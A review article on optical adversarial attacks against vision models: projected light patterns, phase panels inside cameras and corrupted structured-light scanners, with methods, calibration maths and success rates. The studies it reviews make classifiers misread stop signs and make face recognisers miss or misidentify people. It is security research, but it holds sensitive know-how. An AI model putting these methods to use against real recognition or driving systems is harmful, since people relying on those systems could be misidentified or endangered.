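# Structured-light and phase-modulation attacks on vision systems

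## How light can carry an attack on a vision model

A vision model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label, a position or an identity. Optical adversarial attacks make such a model err by changing the light from which a camera forms the image, without painting the object or editing the image file. In *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish digital attacks, which alter the image after the camera has recorded it, from physical attacks, which act before. They class light-based attacks as physical, and as non-invasive because the object itself is not altered.

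Most published attacks target convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, and narrow tasks such as reading traffic signs, according to *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026). Work on vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them, is recent.

### The path of light and the three entry points

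When a camera takes an ordinary photograph, light from a source strikes a surface, which absorbs some of it and reflects the rest. A lens focuses some of the reflected light on a sensor, which measures how much light reaches each pixel during the exposure. Software turns these measurements into an image file, which the model receives. An attacker can interfere with the light at three places.

**The scene's illumination.** The attacker points a projector, laser or lamp at the object, and the extra light changes the colours that reach the camera. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) projected a computed pattern onto a metal stop sign outdoors, and a classifier labelled it a 30 speed-limit sign. *VIPA* (2026) presents a projector attack designed to keep working when the viewpoint changes.

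An attacker can tamper with a camera's optics to change the light on its way to the sensor, leaving the object and its lighting the same. In *Light Lies*, Kim, Kim and Song (2021) placed a computer-controlled panel between a camera's lens and its sensor. Simpler methods include putting a sticker on the lens, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) covers passive attacks of this kind.

A structured-light scanner projects a known pattern onto a surface and works out its shape from how the surface displaces the pattern. Apple's iPhone X used this method to recognise faces. In *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) corrupted the pattern in a scanner they had built. The scanner then computed points in empty air, so the face recogniser received a false shape.

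These categories overlap somewhat. In one version of their attack, Li and colleagues altered the scanner's own pattern. In another, they shone a second projector on the face, which changes both the scene's illumination and the scanner's code. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to defeat face recognition, classifies both versions as lighting changes and puts patterns projected onto faces in a separate class.

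### The perturbation as an optimisation problem

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, computed to make the model err while altering the input little. For an image x and a model f, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, write the attacker's problem as

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ₚ is its size. The choice of p decides what "size" means. With p = 0 it is the number of changed pixels, with p = 2 the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images, and with p = ∞ the largest change at any single pixel. Attackers often turn the problem round. They fix a limit on the size and look for the δ within it that most increases the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer.

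An optical attacker cannot write δ into the image. The attacker controls a device, and physics turns the device's settings into an image. Let u stand for the settings, u₀ for a neutral setting, and T for everything that happens between the settings and the recorded image. The problem becomes

maximise loss(f(T(u)), y) subject to ‖T(u) − T(u₀)‖ < α

where y is the correct label, α is the permitted change, and u must stay within what the device can produce. Gnanasambandam and colleagues use this form, with u as the pattern they send to the projector. Kim and colleagues put the size of the change into the objective instead. They minimise λ times the distance between the two images, minus the loss, and start with a large λ, which keeps the distortion small. They then lower λ step by step until the model errs. Either way the attacker needs a good account of T, because a pattern that works on a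 computer may look quite different after a lens, a coloured surface and a camera have acted on it.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internals to calculate how each small change will affect the loss. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or a substitute model that the attacker hopes will fail in the same way. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists both methods as black-box. Guesmi and colleagues also call an attack black-box if the attacker builds the substitute by querying the victim model, but they call it grey-box if it reuses examples made for one model against other models. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) describes white-box attacks on two open-source systems and a black-box attack on a commercial one.

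An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. In face recognition, these are usually called dodging, where the system fails to recognise the person, and impersonation, where it identifies the person as someone else. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It is usually lower for targeted attacks because only one label counts as success, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

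Fang and colleagues also require that people still recognise the object correctly after the attack. This condition is weaker than invisibility, because a person may see a bright coloured patch on a stop sign and still know that it is a stop sign.

### What projectors, micromirrors and phase panels do to light

A projector works like a camera in reverse. It forms a small image on a chip, and a lens projects an enlarged copy onto the scene. Each pixel on the chip lights one patch of surface, so the attacker can set the brightness and colour of this patterned illumination point by point. A projector can only add light, so it cannot darken a bright patch.

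Many projectors form their image with a digital micromirror device, a chip with one microscopic mirror per pixel. Each mirror tilts between two positions, one that sends light out through the lens and one that sends it to an absorber. The projector therefore makes greys by switching the mirrors faster than the eye can follow. *Spatial structuring of light for undergraduate laboratory* (2020) explains how to strip a projector kit down to its mirror chip and use the chip for optical experiments.

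A mirror that is only on or off cannot by itself change the phase of light, which is the wave's position within its cycle. *Turning Optical Complex Media into Universal Reconfigurable Linear Operators by Wavefront Shaping* (2018) describes a way to control phase using such mirrors. The experimenter displays a pattern of fine stripes on the mirrors, which splits the beam into several, and blocks all but one. The position of the stripes sets the phase of the remaining beam.

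A phase spatial light modulator (SLM) changes the phase of light directly. It usually consists of a layer of liquid crystal over a reflecting silicon chip. A voltage at each pixel turns the liquid-crystal molecules, which delays the light passing through them without dimming it. This works properly for only one polarisation, so Kim and colleagues put a polariser in front of their panel. The term "spatial light modulator" also covers micromirror devices, as the hardware survey in *Light fields in complex media* (2017) shows, so a paper that mentions an SLM may be about changing brightness or phase.

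Kim and colleagues placed their phase panel in the Fourier plane, one focal length behind a lens, where light is sorted by spatial frequency, or fineness of detail. A panel placed where the image forms would not change the picture, because sensors record the intensity of light and not its phase. In the Fourier plane, broad, smooth shading passes near the centre and fine texture passes further out, so a panel there can delay the fine detail relative to the coarse. When a second lens recombines the light into an image, the parts add up differently, which changes the shape of the small patch that each point of the object spreads into. This patch is called the point spread function (PSF). In their model of the camera, the recorded image is the original with every point replaced by the same PSF, so the attacker can design an unusual blur for the whole picture but cannot change each pixel separately.

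### Two meanings of "phase" and of "structured light"

Two papers from 2021 have "Optical Adversarial Attack" in their titles but use different methods. Gnanasambandam and colleagues shine a pattern on an object, while Kim and colleagues delay light inside a camera. The word "phase" can add to the confusion, because in 3D scanning it refers to the position of projected stripes rather than to a delay in the light itself.

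Jeon, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *LD-SLRO*, set out the standard measuring method, fringe projection profilometry. A projector casts stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a smooth wave, and shifts them sideways by a known amount between photographs. At one camera pixel, photograph number i has the brightness

Iᵢ = A + B cos(φ + δᵢ)

where A is the average brightness, B is the strength of the stripes, δᵢ is the known shift (not the perturbation δ above), and φ is the fringe phase, the position of that point within one cycle of the stripe pattern. Four photographs, each shifted by a further quarter of a cycle, are enough to find it:

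tan φ = (I₄ − I₂) / (I₁ − I₃)

A and B both cancel, so steady background light and how dark the skin or paint is do not affect the result, as long as the stripes remain visible and the sensor does not saturate.

The formula gives the position within a stripe but doesn't identify the stripe. In a step called phase unwrapping, the scanner finds the stripe's number, often by also projecting a series of black-and-white patterns, and adds that many whole cycles to the phase. Once the scanner has identified which projector column lit a camera pixel, it triangulates the depth from the known positions of the projector and camera, so an error in the fringe phase causes an error in depth.

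The phase of visible light completes a cycle in about half a thousandth of a millimetre, and no ordinary camera records it. A cycle of fringe phase is one stripe on the surface, wide enough to photograph. The "phase shifting attack" described by Li and colleagues moves parts of the stripes without changing the phase of the light waves.

"Structured light" also has two meanings. Gnanasambandam and colleagues use "structured illumination" to mean any light with a computed pattern, and their set-up doesn't measure depth. Jeon and colleagues and Li and colleagues use "structured light" to mean a method of measuring 3D shape. An attack *with* structured light therefore targets an ordinary camera's classifier, while an attack *on* structured light targets a depth scanner.

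### Measuring the size of a change

Authors usually support a claim that an attack is subtle with a number that compares the attacked image with a baseline image, the same scene without the attack. The commonest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For images with brightness levels from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error: square the difference at every pixel, take the average, then the square root. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Kim and colleagues report an average of 33.98 dB for their simulated attack on ResNet50, a widely used classifier. Dividing 33.98 by 20 gives 1.699, and 10 to that power is 50, so the RMSE is 255 / 50, or about 5 grey levels.

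That could be a change of 5 levels at every pixel, or of 51 levels at one pixel in a hundred and none elsewhere. The values also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 9.77 dB. An image one standard deviation below the average has an RMSE of about 16 levels.

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) because PSNR matches perceived quality poorly. It compares two images in small windows, by average brightness (μ), contrast (σ) and the degree to which their details rise and fall together (σ₁₂):

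SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers near zero. The score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. In the paper's demonstration, several damaged copies of one photograph had the same mean squared error, and so the same PSNR. A copy with its overall brightness shifted scored 0.99, and a blurred copy scored 0.71. SSIM therefore penalizes an even change in brightness very little, and this is one of the effects a projector produces.

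Neither measure deals with colour as such. CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination, compares two colours by lightness, chroma (strength of colour) and hue. Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, give the full calculation, which has the form

ΔE₀₀ = √(l² + c² + h² + R·c·h)

Here l, c and h are the three differences, each divided by a weight that depends on the colours, and R is a correction that matters mainly for blues. To compare whole images, one can average the result over all pixels. The formula is only for small colour differences. The standard's scope, as published by BSI, the British standards body, also excludes areas that appear to emit light or to reflect it like a mirror, so it doesn't cover a projected spot bright enough to look like a lamp.

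All three numbers depend on the baseline. Gnanasambandam and colleagues measured their baseline with the projector already casting an even light at 140 out of 255, so their figures include what the pattern adds to that light but not how much the even light brightens the scene.

### An early experiment

In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) used an office projector and a webcam to carry out one of the first projector attacks on a deep-learning classifier. They fixed a printed picture of a horse to a wall and projected onto it a black square of 32 by 32 pixels with a single lit pixel. They chose the pixel's position and colour using differential evolution, a search method that kept a population of candidate patterns, tested each one on the real scene, and refined those that most reduced the classifier's confidence. The search needed only the model's outputs, so the attack was black-box.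 The probability of "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. With a toy car, the probability of "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and the classifier labelled it "truck".

A second round of tests makes these results look less impressive. Nichols and Jasper used ten toy figures, one for each class the model knew, and compared the optimised pixel with a randomly placed one and with plain white light. None of these fooled the model on four of the toys. For the toy airplane, the average probability of the correct class fell from 1.00 to 0.15 under white light, 0.11 with a random pixel and 0.13 with the optimised pixel. The 0.13 is an average over all 200 photographs from the search, including poor candidates, so it understates the effect of the best pattern. But the lowest score in the search was 0.014, and one of the 20 photographs under plain white light scored 0.017. For the airplane, at least, the extra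 light caused nearly all of the drop, and the choice of pixel hardly mattered. An even-light baseline like that of Gnanasambandam and colleagues guards against attributing such errors to the pattern, because it requires the classifier to be right under the projector's plain light first.

Nichols and Jasper describe their lit square as "visually perceptible but transient". They found that results varied a good deal with the position of the toy, even with no added light. They also listed several obstacles that a digital attacker does not face. Added light cannot turn a dark colour white, the angle of projection and the texture of the surface alter the reflected colours, and the camera adjusts its colour balance in response to the attack.

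## Projected patterns computed from a measured model of projector, surface and camera

If an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation for a photograph of an object and projects it onto the object, the camera will not record the same pattern. The projector's brightness does not rise in proportion to its input values, the surface absorbs some colours more than others, and daylight or room light adds to what the camera records. Purdue University's *New advances in adversarial attack using computational optics* (2021) gives the example of a pure red signal that looks pink on the object. Gnanasambandam and colleagues found that these effects weaken an uncorrected pattern so much that the classifier still gives the right label.

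Brightening the projection does not restore a pattern altered by the surface. Nayar, Peri and colleagues, in *A Projection System with Radiometric Compensation for Screen Imperfections*, point out that a surface multiplies the light that falls on it. A brick that reflects half as much light as the mortar around it looks half as bright as the mortar under both weak and strong lamps. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that Daimo and colleagues simulated the scene with computer graphics to design patterns to fool networks that estimate distance from a single photograph. The patterns did worse in reality than in simulation, because reflectance, ambient light and camera noise are hard to simulate.

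In their optical adversarial attack (OPAD), Gnanasambandam and colleagues measure the real scene and correct the projected pattern in advance. The correction comes from display research. Nayar and colleagues wanted to show pictures on brick walls and curtains, so they measured how each point of the surface responded to the projector and altered each picture to cancel the surface's markings. On a test screen with dark grey squares, the typical error exceeded 60 grey levels for some pictures without correction and stayed below 3 with it. Grossberg, Peri and colleagues (2004) applied the idea to solid objects in *Making One Object Look like Another*. OPAD uses their model of projector and camera, but to search for a small change that makes a classifier err.

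### The model: g = V M(f) + b

For each point on the object, the model is

g = V M(f) + b

**f** is the colour that the attacker sends to the projector, as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue.

**M** turns those numbers into the light the projector emits. It acts on each colour separately and is nonlinear, so doubling the input does not double the light. It is a property of the projector, so it stays the same for every scene.

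**V** is a 3 × 3 matrix that gives the share of each projector colour that reaches each of the camera's three colour channels after reflection. It differs from point to point because a printed letter and the paper beside it reflect light differently.

**b** is the background light that the camera records at that point, and **g** is the colour in the captured image.

For the red channel alone, the equation reads

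g_R = V_RR M_R(f_R) + V_RG M_G(f_G) + V_RB M_B(f_B) + b_R

Some of the projector's green and blue light therefore ends up in the camera's red channel. To derive each entry of V, Nayar and colleagues multiply three quantities together at each wavelength λ and add up the products over all wavelengths:

∫ w(λ) s(λ) q(λ) dλ

Here w is the spectrum of one projector colour, s is the reflectance of the surface and q is the sensitivity of one camera channel. The projector's colour bands overlap with the camera's, so colours mix even on a white wall. A red signal looks pink when it also raises the camera's green and blue values.

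OPAD's model is simple because it ties each camera pixel to one projector pixel, so it leaves out light that bounces from one part of the object to another. *VIPA* describes a fuller alternative, the light transport matrix, which links every projector pixel to every camera pixel. That matrix captures the bounced light, but it requires many measurements and a strictly controlled room. OPAD's model also leaves out blur. Gnanasambandam and colleagues work around this by computing one change for a whole block of pixels, often 8 by 8, since lenses would blur anything finer.

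The attacker must also know which projector pixel lights which camera pixel. Nayar and colleagues matched them by projecting 1,024 small squares in coded combinations, which took ten images, with an error of less than 0.6 pixels.

### Measuring the model with six photographs

Gnanasambandam and colleagues need six photographs of each scene to find M, V and b. One shows the object under an even grey light of 85 out of 255. Three more each raise one colour, red, green or blue, to 140. The differences between these photographs give the proportions in V. For example, if raising the red light increases the camera's red value by 0.20 and its green value by 0.05 (illustrative numbers), the projector's red light affects the green channel a quarter as much as the red channel for that object.

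The obvious way to find the curve M is to photograph the object at all 256 brightness levels. Two photographs can replace them. One shows the object under an even grey of 140, and the other under a pattern that runs through all 256 levels again and again across the frame. After undoing the colour mixing, Gnanasambandam and colleagues compute at each pixel

n = (g̃ − g̃₈₅) / (g̃₁₄₀ − g̃₈₅)

where g̃ is the unmixed value under the varied pattern, and the subscripts mark the values under the two even greys. The subtraction removes the background light and the division removes the surface's reflectance. What remains depends only on the projector, so thousands of pixels, each lit at its own level and on its own patch of surface, all supply points on the same curve.

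The fit is poor at both ends of the projector's range. At high settings, a slight change in the input produces a large change in light, and in the dark range, the reverse calculation from light to input becomes unstable. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore keep to the middle of the range, so the attacker cannot use all the light the projector could emit.

### Computing a pattern that the projector can produce

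The attack starts from an even light f₀, which gives the baseline image g₀ = V M(f₀) + b. The attacker then looks for a change δ to the projector's input that solves

maximise L(V M(f₀ + δ) + b, target)

subject to ‖V M(f₀ + δ) + b − g₀‖ < α

and 0 ≤ f₀ + δ ≤ 1

L measures how strongly the classifier favours the chosen wrong label. The limit α applies to the captured image rather than the projected pattern, because a strong pattern may leave only a faint trace on a dull surface. The pattern must also stay within the projector's range, from no light to its maximum output.

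Solving this directly is awkward, since V and M sit inside the function to be maximised. Gnanasambandam and colleagues simplify it by working with the change in the captured image, η = g − g₀. The problem then looks like an ordinary digital attack on a photograph, except that η must belong to Ω, the set of changes that the projector can produce on this object. They enforce that condition at every step:

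1. Run one step of a standard digital attack, which proposes a change η to the captured image.
2. Run the model backwards to find the projector input that would produce g₀ + η.
3. Replace any input below 0 with 0 and any input above 1 with 1.
4. Run the model forwards again and subtract g₀. The result is a change that the projector can produce, and the next step starts from it.

The digital attack is usually projected gradient descent, which changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the likelihood of the wrong label. "Projected" here, like "projection step" for steps 2 to 4, refers to moving a point back into a permitted set, not to projectors. The extra steps add little computation to the digital attack, because V is a matrix multiplication and M is a lookup table.

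Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested the condition Ω on a cardigan by computing a pattern in a single step, with and without it. Without Ω, the classifier labelled the computed image "vestment", but the image contained colours that the projector could not produce on the wool. With Ω, the classifier labelled both the computed image and the photograph of the lit cardigan "sweatshirt".

The paper uses α for two quantities. In the equations, it is a limit on the total change, but in the list of experimental settings it is the size of one step. Most attacks ran for 20 steps, so a pixel could have changed by more than 5% of the full range even when α was listed as 0.05.

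### Room for change at a single pixel

An illustration with invented numbers shows why some surfaces resist. Take one pixel and one colour, and let the emitted light run from 0 to 1. The surface returns V = 0.6 of the projector's light to the camera, the background contributes b = 0.2, and the even base light is 0.3. The camera records

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.38

The pixel's value falls from 0.38 to 0.20 when the projector is dark at that pixel and rises to 0.80 at full power, so the attacker can change it by anything from −0.18 to +0.42.

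A duller surface with V = 0.1 gives a pixel value of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.23 under the same base light. The value can now vary only between 0.20 and 0.30, a change of −0.03 to +0.07, which is a sixth of the previous range in each direction.

The attacker can darken parts of the object only because the projector first casts an even base light over all of it. Projecting less light onto a part then makes it darker than in the baseline image.

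Saturation limits how much the attacker can brighten a pixel. If V stays at 0.6 and the base light at 0.3, but strong background light raises b to 0.7, the pixel records 0.88. Full projector power would bring it to 1.30, but the camera cannot record values above 1, so the attacker can add only 0.12.

With three colours, the reachable values at a pixel form a slanted box in colour space. A matte, pale fabric gives a large box, while black paint absorbs most of the light and shrinks the box in every direction. A glossy surface reflects much of the light at one angle, so a camera at that angle records a saturated highlight and a camera elsewhere records little of the pattern. Gnanasambandam and colleagues name an apple as a difficult object because it reflects the light, and a bright red shirt because its red value is already too strong. The same limits affect projectors used for display. *Perceptually-Based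 Optimization for Radiometric Projector Compensation* (Akiyama, Fukiage and Nishida, 2022) reports that corrections often fail in bright surroundings or on high-contrast surfaces because they require light outside the projector's range.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The most an attacker can lower the correct label's score is therefore exactly the sum, over all pixels, of the size of each pixel's weight times how far that pixel can change in the direction that lowers the score. If every pixel can change only a sixth as far, the largest possible drop is also a sixth as large. The attack works only if the projector can produce a change that stays within α and moves the score across the decision boundary.

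Gnanasambandam and colleagues call this a theoretical guarantee and say they know exactly which objects an attacker can and cannot attack. That claim is too strong for the networks they tested, which are not linear. The geometry determines how much an attacker can change each pixel, but not the distance to a deep network's decision boundary, which depends on the network, the object and the label the attacker wants. The analysis also led them to accept that OPAD cannot go unnoticed, and to suggest defences that use the limits of the optics.

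### Trials on everyday objects

The main experiment used a cardigan, a basketball, a coffee mug and a teddy bear. For each object, Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried four wrong labels, two ways of measuring the size of the change, and two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, for a total of 64 attacks. The attacks were white-box and targeted, and 31 of them (48%) succeeded.

| Object | Poncho | Wool | Buckler (a small shield) | Whiskey jug | Total |
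|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardigan | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |
| Basketball | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 16 |
| Mug | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 16 |
| Teddy bear | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 16 |

The choice of classifier made little difference, with 17 of 32 attacks succeeding against VGG-16 and 14 of 32 against ResNet-50. The way the perturbation's size was measured made almost no difference. The object mattered far more, which Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute to the optics.

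The table only partly fits that explanation. Attacks on the mug succeeded in three of four attempts when the target was "whiskey jug", but in only one of twelve with other targets. All three successes with the teddy bear had "wool" as the target. If only the surface mattered, "jug" would be about as hard to achieve for a mug as "poncho", so the similarity between the object and the target label also seems to matter. The teddy bear also fits the theory poorly, since fabric and rough surfaces are supposed to be easy to attack. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute its resistance to a poor response to coloured light, but they don't publish measurements of the reachable range for each object, which would settle the question. They tested only one object of each kind, so the success rates for these four objects can't be generalised to other cardigans or mugs.

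The design avoids a weakness of the experiments by Nichols and Jasper, where plain white light caused much of the error. Each classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, so extra light alone would rarely produce the one the attacker had picked beforehand.

Purdue University's announcement says the researchers could turn an object into "any desired class in a single-shot". A success rate of 48% does not support "any desired class". "Single-shot" is fair if it means that the attacker projects one finished pattern without refining it on the scene, but the attacker first takes six calibration photographs.

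In a second experiment, Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested whether OPAD's detailed model improves on the simpler calibration used by Nguyen, Arora and colleagues in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, which applies one colour correction to the whole picture. They gave both methods the same attack algorithm, so that only the calibration differed. The object was a book, the classifier was VGG-16, and the targets were 15 randomly drawn labels, including "black swan", "microphone" and "pretzel".

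OPAD succeeded with 10 of the 15 targets, including all 3 with which the simpler correction succeeded. If the two methods were equally good, the same method would win on all seven targets where they differed only about once in 64 times. This is decent evidence that measuring each point of the surface helps, at least on a printed cover whose colours vary from place to place. The gap could be much smaller on a plain object.

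For the book, the strength needed also depended on the target class. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried α at 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The attack targeting "comic book" first succeeded at 1.0, and the one targeting "pretzel" succeeded only at 1.5. At the setting just below each success, the classifier's output was "packet", which would have counted as a success for an untargeted attack.

All of these attacks were white-box. For black-box attacks, Gnanasambandam and colleagues computed a pattern on one classifier and tested it on the other. They show one success with a fountain and one with a teddy bear. These two chosen examples show that such a transfer can happen, but not how often it does.

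### The stop sign under changed camera settings

In the demonstration closest to practical use, the classifier read an outdoor stop sign as a 30 speed-limit sign. This classifier was a small network trained on German traffic signs, while the other trials used general classifiers.

An attacker usually cannot control the victim's camera, so Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested whether a finished pattern still works when the camera's position or settings change. They computed a pattern that made the classifier label the metal stop sign "speed limit 60". The label stayed the same when they moved the camera 30 degrees around the sign, zoomed in, or zoomed out moderately. When they zoomed out a long way, the label went back to "stop". They give no reason, but zooming out makes the sign cover fewer pixels, which would average away the fine parts of the pattern.

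They also varied the ISO setting, which controls how strongly a camera amplifies the light it records. They had computed the pattern for ISO 800, and it worked at 200, 400, 800 and 1600. At 3200 it failed because many pixels saturated, the same limit as in the example with strong background light.

These tests are single photographs rather than repeated trials, so they don't show how often the attack would work on a moving car's camera. *VIPA* classes OPAD as a method for one view and one classifier. The 30-degree result is consistent with that, because Gnanasambandam and colleagues computed the pattern for one camera position and it happened to work from another too.

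### Light patterns on faces

The colour correction that did poorly on the book had done well on faces in a 2020 test by Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at Visa. They used 50 volunteers, a webcam and an office projector in a room with fixed lighting. *Face De-Identification* credits this work with pioneering the use of projected patterns to defeat face recognition.

Their calibration has a position step and a colour step. For position, software finds landmarks such as the eyes in both the camera's view and the projector's view, and computes the mapping between them. For colour, the attacker projects patches on a white background, photographs them, and fits a single function that converts the wanted colour into the colour to send. In OPAD's terms, this assumes that V is the same everywhere and that skin has the same V as the white background. Volunteers could also adjust the projector's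 brightness and colour by hand, which suggests that the fitted function was not always enough.

People move, so the pattern must tolerate small shifts. The usual method is to compute the loss separately for many shifted, rotated and resized copies of the face, which is slow. Nguyen and colleagues instead average the copies into one blurred face and look for a pattern that works on both the average and the original. The copies are shifted by up to 40 pixels, rotated by up to 60 degrees and scaled from half to double size. Averaging reduces precision somewhat but makes the computation fast enough to use on the spot.

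A face recogniser turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold so that only one in 10,000 comparisons between different people would pass. They attacked two open-source systems, FaceNet and SphereFace, with full access to both. They also attacked an unnamed commercial system, using patterns computed on FaceNet.

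| Task | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate one of three other celebrities | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
| Impersonate the five most similar faces in a database | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | not tested |
| Avoid recognition | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Choosing a look-alike gave no visible advantage, although the groups are too small to rule one out. The 15 successes against the commercial system are the most important result, because the attackers had no access to its internals and its designers had presumably tried to make it reliable.

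Each volunteer faced the camera for about 30 seconds while moving naturally, and an impersonation counted as successful if any image from that time passed the threshold. This criterion suits a door lock that keeps trying until it finds a match, but it overstates how well the attack would work against a system that takes one photograph, which gives the attacker far fewer chances. The criterion may also explain part of the contrast with the book, where one photograph had to produce one label out of 1,000. Skin also varies less in colour than a book cover, so a single correction causes less error on a face.

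Nguyen and colleagues report no comparison with plain or random light. Any strong light on a face may spoil a match, so the 10 out of 10 scores for avoiding recognition do not show how much the computed pattern contributed. The missing comparison matters little for impersonation, since a random pattern is unlikely to make a volunteer resemble Rowan Atkinson.

Some attempts failed because the light covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected it. Patterns confined to the cheeks or forehead worked better. Strong room light, a poorly focused projector and extreme head positions also caused failures. Nguyen and colleagues did not systematically test how lighting, pose or a different threshold would change the rates.

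Later attacks on face recognition model some of the physical effects that the single colour correction leaves out. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, model how skin reflects the projected light together with natural light, and simulate a camera's processing before it saves an image. According to *Face De-Identification*, they also fit the pattern to a 3D model of the face, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had matched a few landmarks. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (2025) instead adapts the digital attack to the resolution and colours that a small projector can reproduce. With this adaptation, similarity scores were on average 14% lower for the real face than for the computed image.

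## Projected patterns found with a learned simulator or by trial on the real scene

OPAD's formula leaves out blur and light that bounces between surfaces in the scene. Instead of using such a formula, an attacker can photograph the scene under many patterns and train a neural network to predict the photograph that a new pattern would produce. An attacker can also work without prediction by projecting candidate patterns onto the real object one after another and creating new candidates from the best ones.

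### A network that imitates the projector and camera

In *SPAA* ("stealthy projector-based adversarial attack"), Huang and Ling (2020) trained a neural network to simulate how projected patterns appear to the camera. White-box attacks use gradients to calculate the effect of each small change to the input. Measuring a gradient on a real scene is impractical. The pattern has 256 × 256 pixels with three colours each, so a single step would take 196,608 photographs. A neural network is differentiable, which means that software can work backwards through its layers and compute all of those effects in one pass. Huang and Ling therefore connect their simulator to the classifier and treat the pair as one function that turns a projector pattern into a label.

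The simulator, PCNet, has two parts and takes three images as input: the pattern, a photograph of the scene under plain grey projector light, and a mask of the areas the projector lights directly. Huang and Ling train it separately for each scene, using 500 patterns and photographs of the scene under those patterns.

WarpingNet handles the geometry by learning where each part of the pattern lands in the camera's view. It first applies a shift, rotation and stretch to the whole pattern, then a smooth bend, and finally fine local corrections.

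**ShadingNet** deals with colour and brightness. It starts from a rough estimate, made by multiplying the warped pattern by the mask and the grey-light photograph, pixel by pixel. A dark patch of the object therefore stays fairly dark under bright light, and a shadowed area that the projector cannot reach stays unchanged. ShadingNet learns to correct this estimate. Its layers combine neighbouring pixels, so it can model some of the blur and bounced light.

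PCNet's predictions differed from the real photographs by an average L2 distance of 10.5 on 200 colourful test images per scene, or 12.0 without the mask and the rough guess. The attacks changed the photographs by only 6 to 12 on the same measure. PCNet's errors are probably smaller during an attack, because attack patterns stay closer to plain grey than the test images did, but a pattern that barely fools the classifier in simulation could still easily fail in reality.

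### Alternating between two aims

SPAA deals with this problem by pushing the attack further than the simulation requires. It starts from an even grey and repeats these steps 50 times:

1. PCNet predicts the photograph, and the classifier computes the probability of the target label.
2. If that probability is below 0.9, or if the predicted change is smaller than a threshold d, the algorithm takes a step of size 2 that raises the probability.
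3. Otherwise, it takes a step of size 1 that makes the visible change smaller.
4. It cuts off any values outside the projector's range.

The method returns the pattern with the smallest change among those that fooled the classifier in simulation. For an untargeted attack, it lowers the probability of the correct label instead of raising that of another label.

The algorithm keeps strengthening the attack until the change reaches the threshold d, even if the classifier is already wrong. The final change therefore tends to be near d or somewhat above it, whereas OPAD's α is an upper limit. Huang and Ling also tried minimising a weighted sum of the two aims, but alternating between them worked better.

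### Success on 13 scenes

Huang and Ling tested SPAA on 13 scenes and three classifiers. They tried ten target labels and one untargeted attack per scene and classifier, so each targeted rate below is calculated from 130 attacks.

Huang and Ling compared their method with two others. One runs a digital attack on the photograph, then uses a second network to work out which pattern would produce the altered photograph. The other is Nichols and Jasper's search for one lit pixel. Huang and Ling enlarged the pixel to a 41-by-41-pixel square because a single pixel never produced a successful targeted attack at this resolution.

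| Targeted attacks | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA, d = 5 | 41.5% | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| SPAA, d = 7 | 67.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| SPAA, d = 9 | 76.2% | 95.4% | 90.0% |
| SPAA, d = 11 | 76.9% | 97.7% | 94.6% |
| Two-step method | 20.0% | 40.8% | 33.8% |
| Lit square | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A larger change makes the attack more reliable, but most of the gain comes from the first increases. On Inception v3, raising the size of the change from 5 to 7 adds 26 percentage points, while raising it from 9 to 11 adds less than one.

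The fairest comparison with the two-step method is at d = 7, where both methods changed the photographs by about the same L2 distance and SPAA succeeded two to three times as often. At d = 5, where the two methods produced about the same colour difference instead, SPAA succeeded about twice as often.

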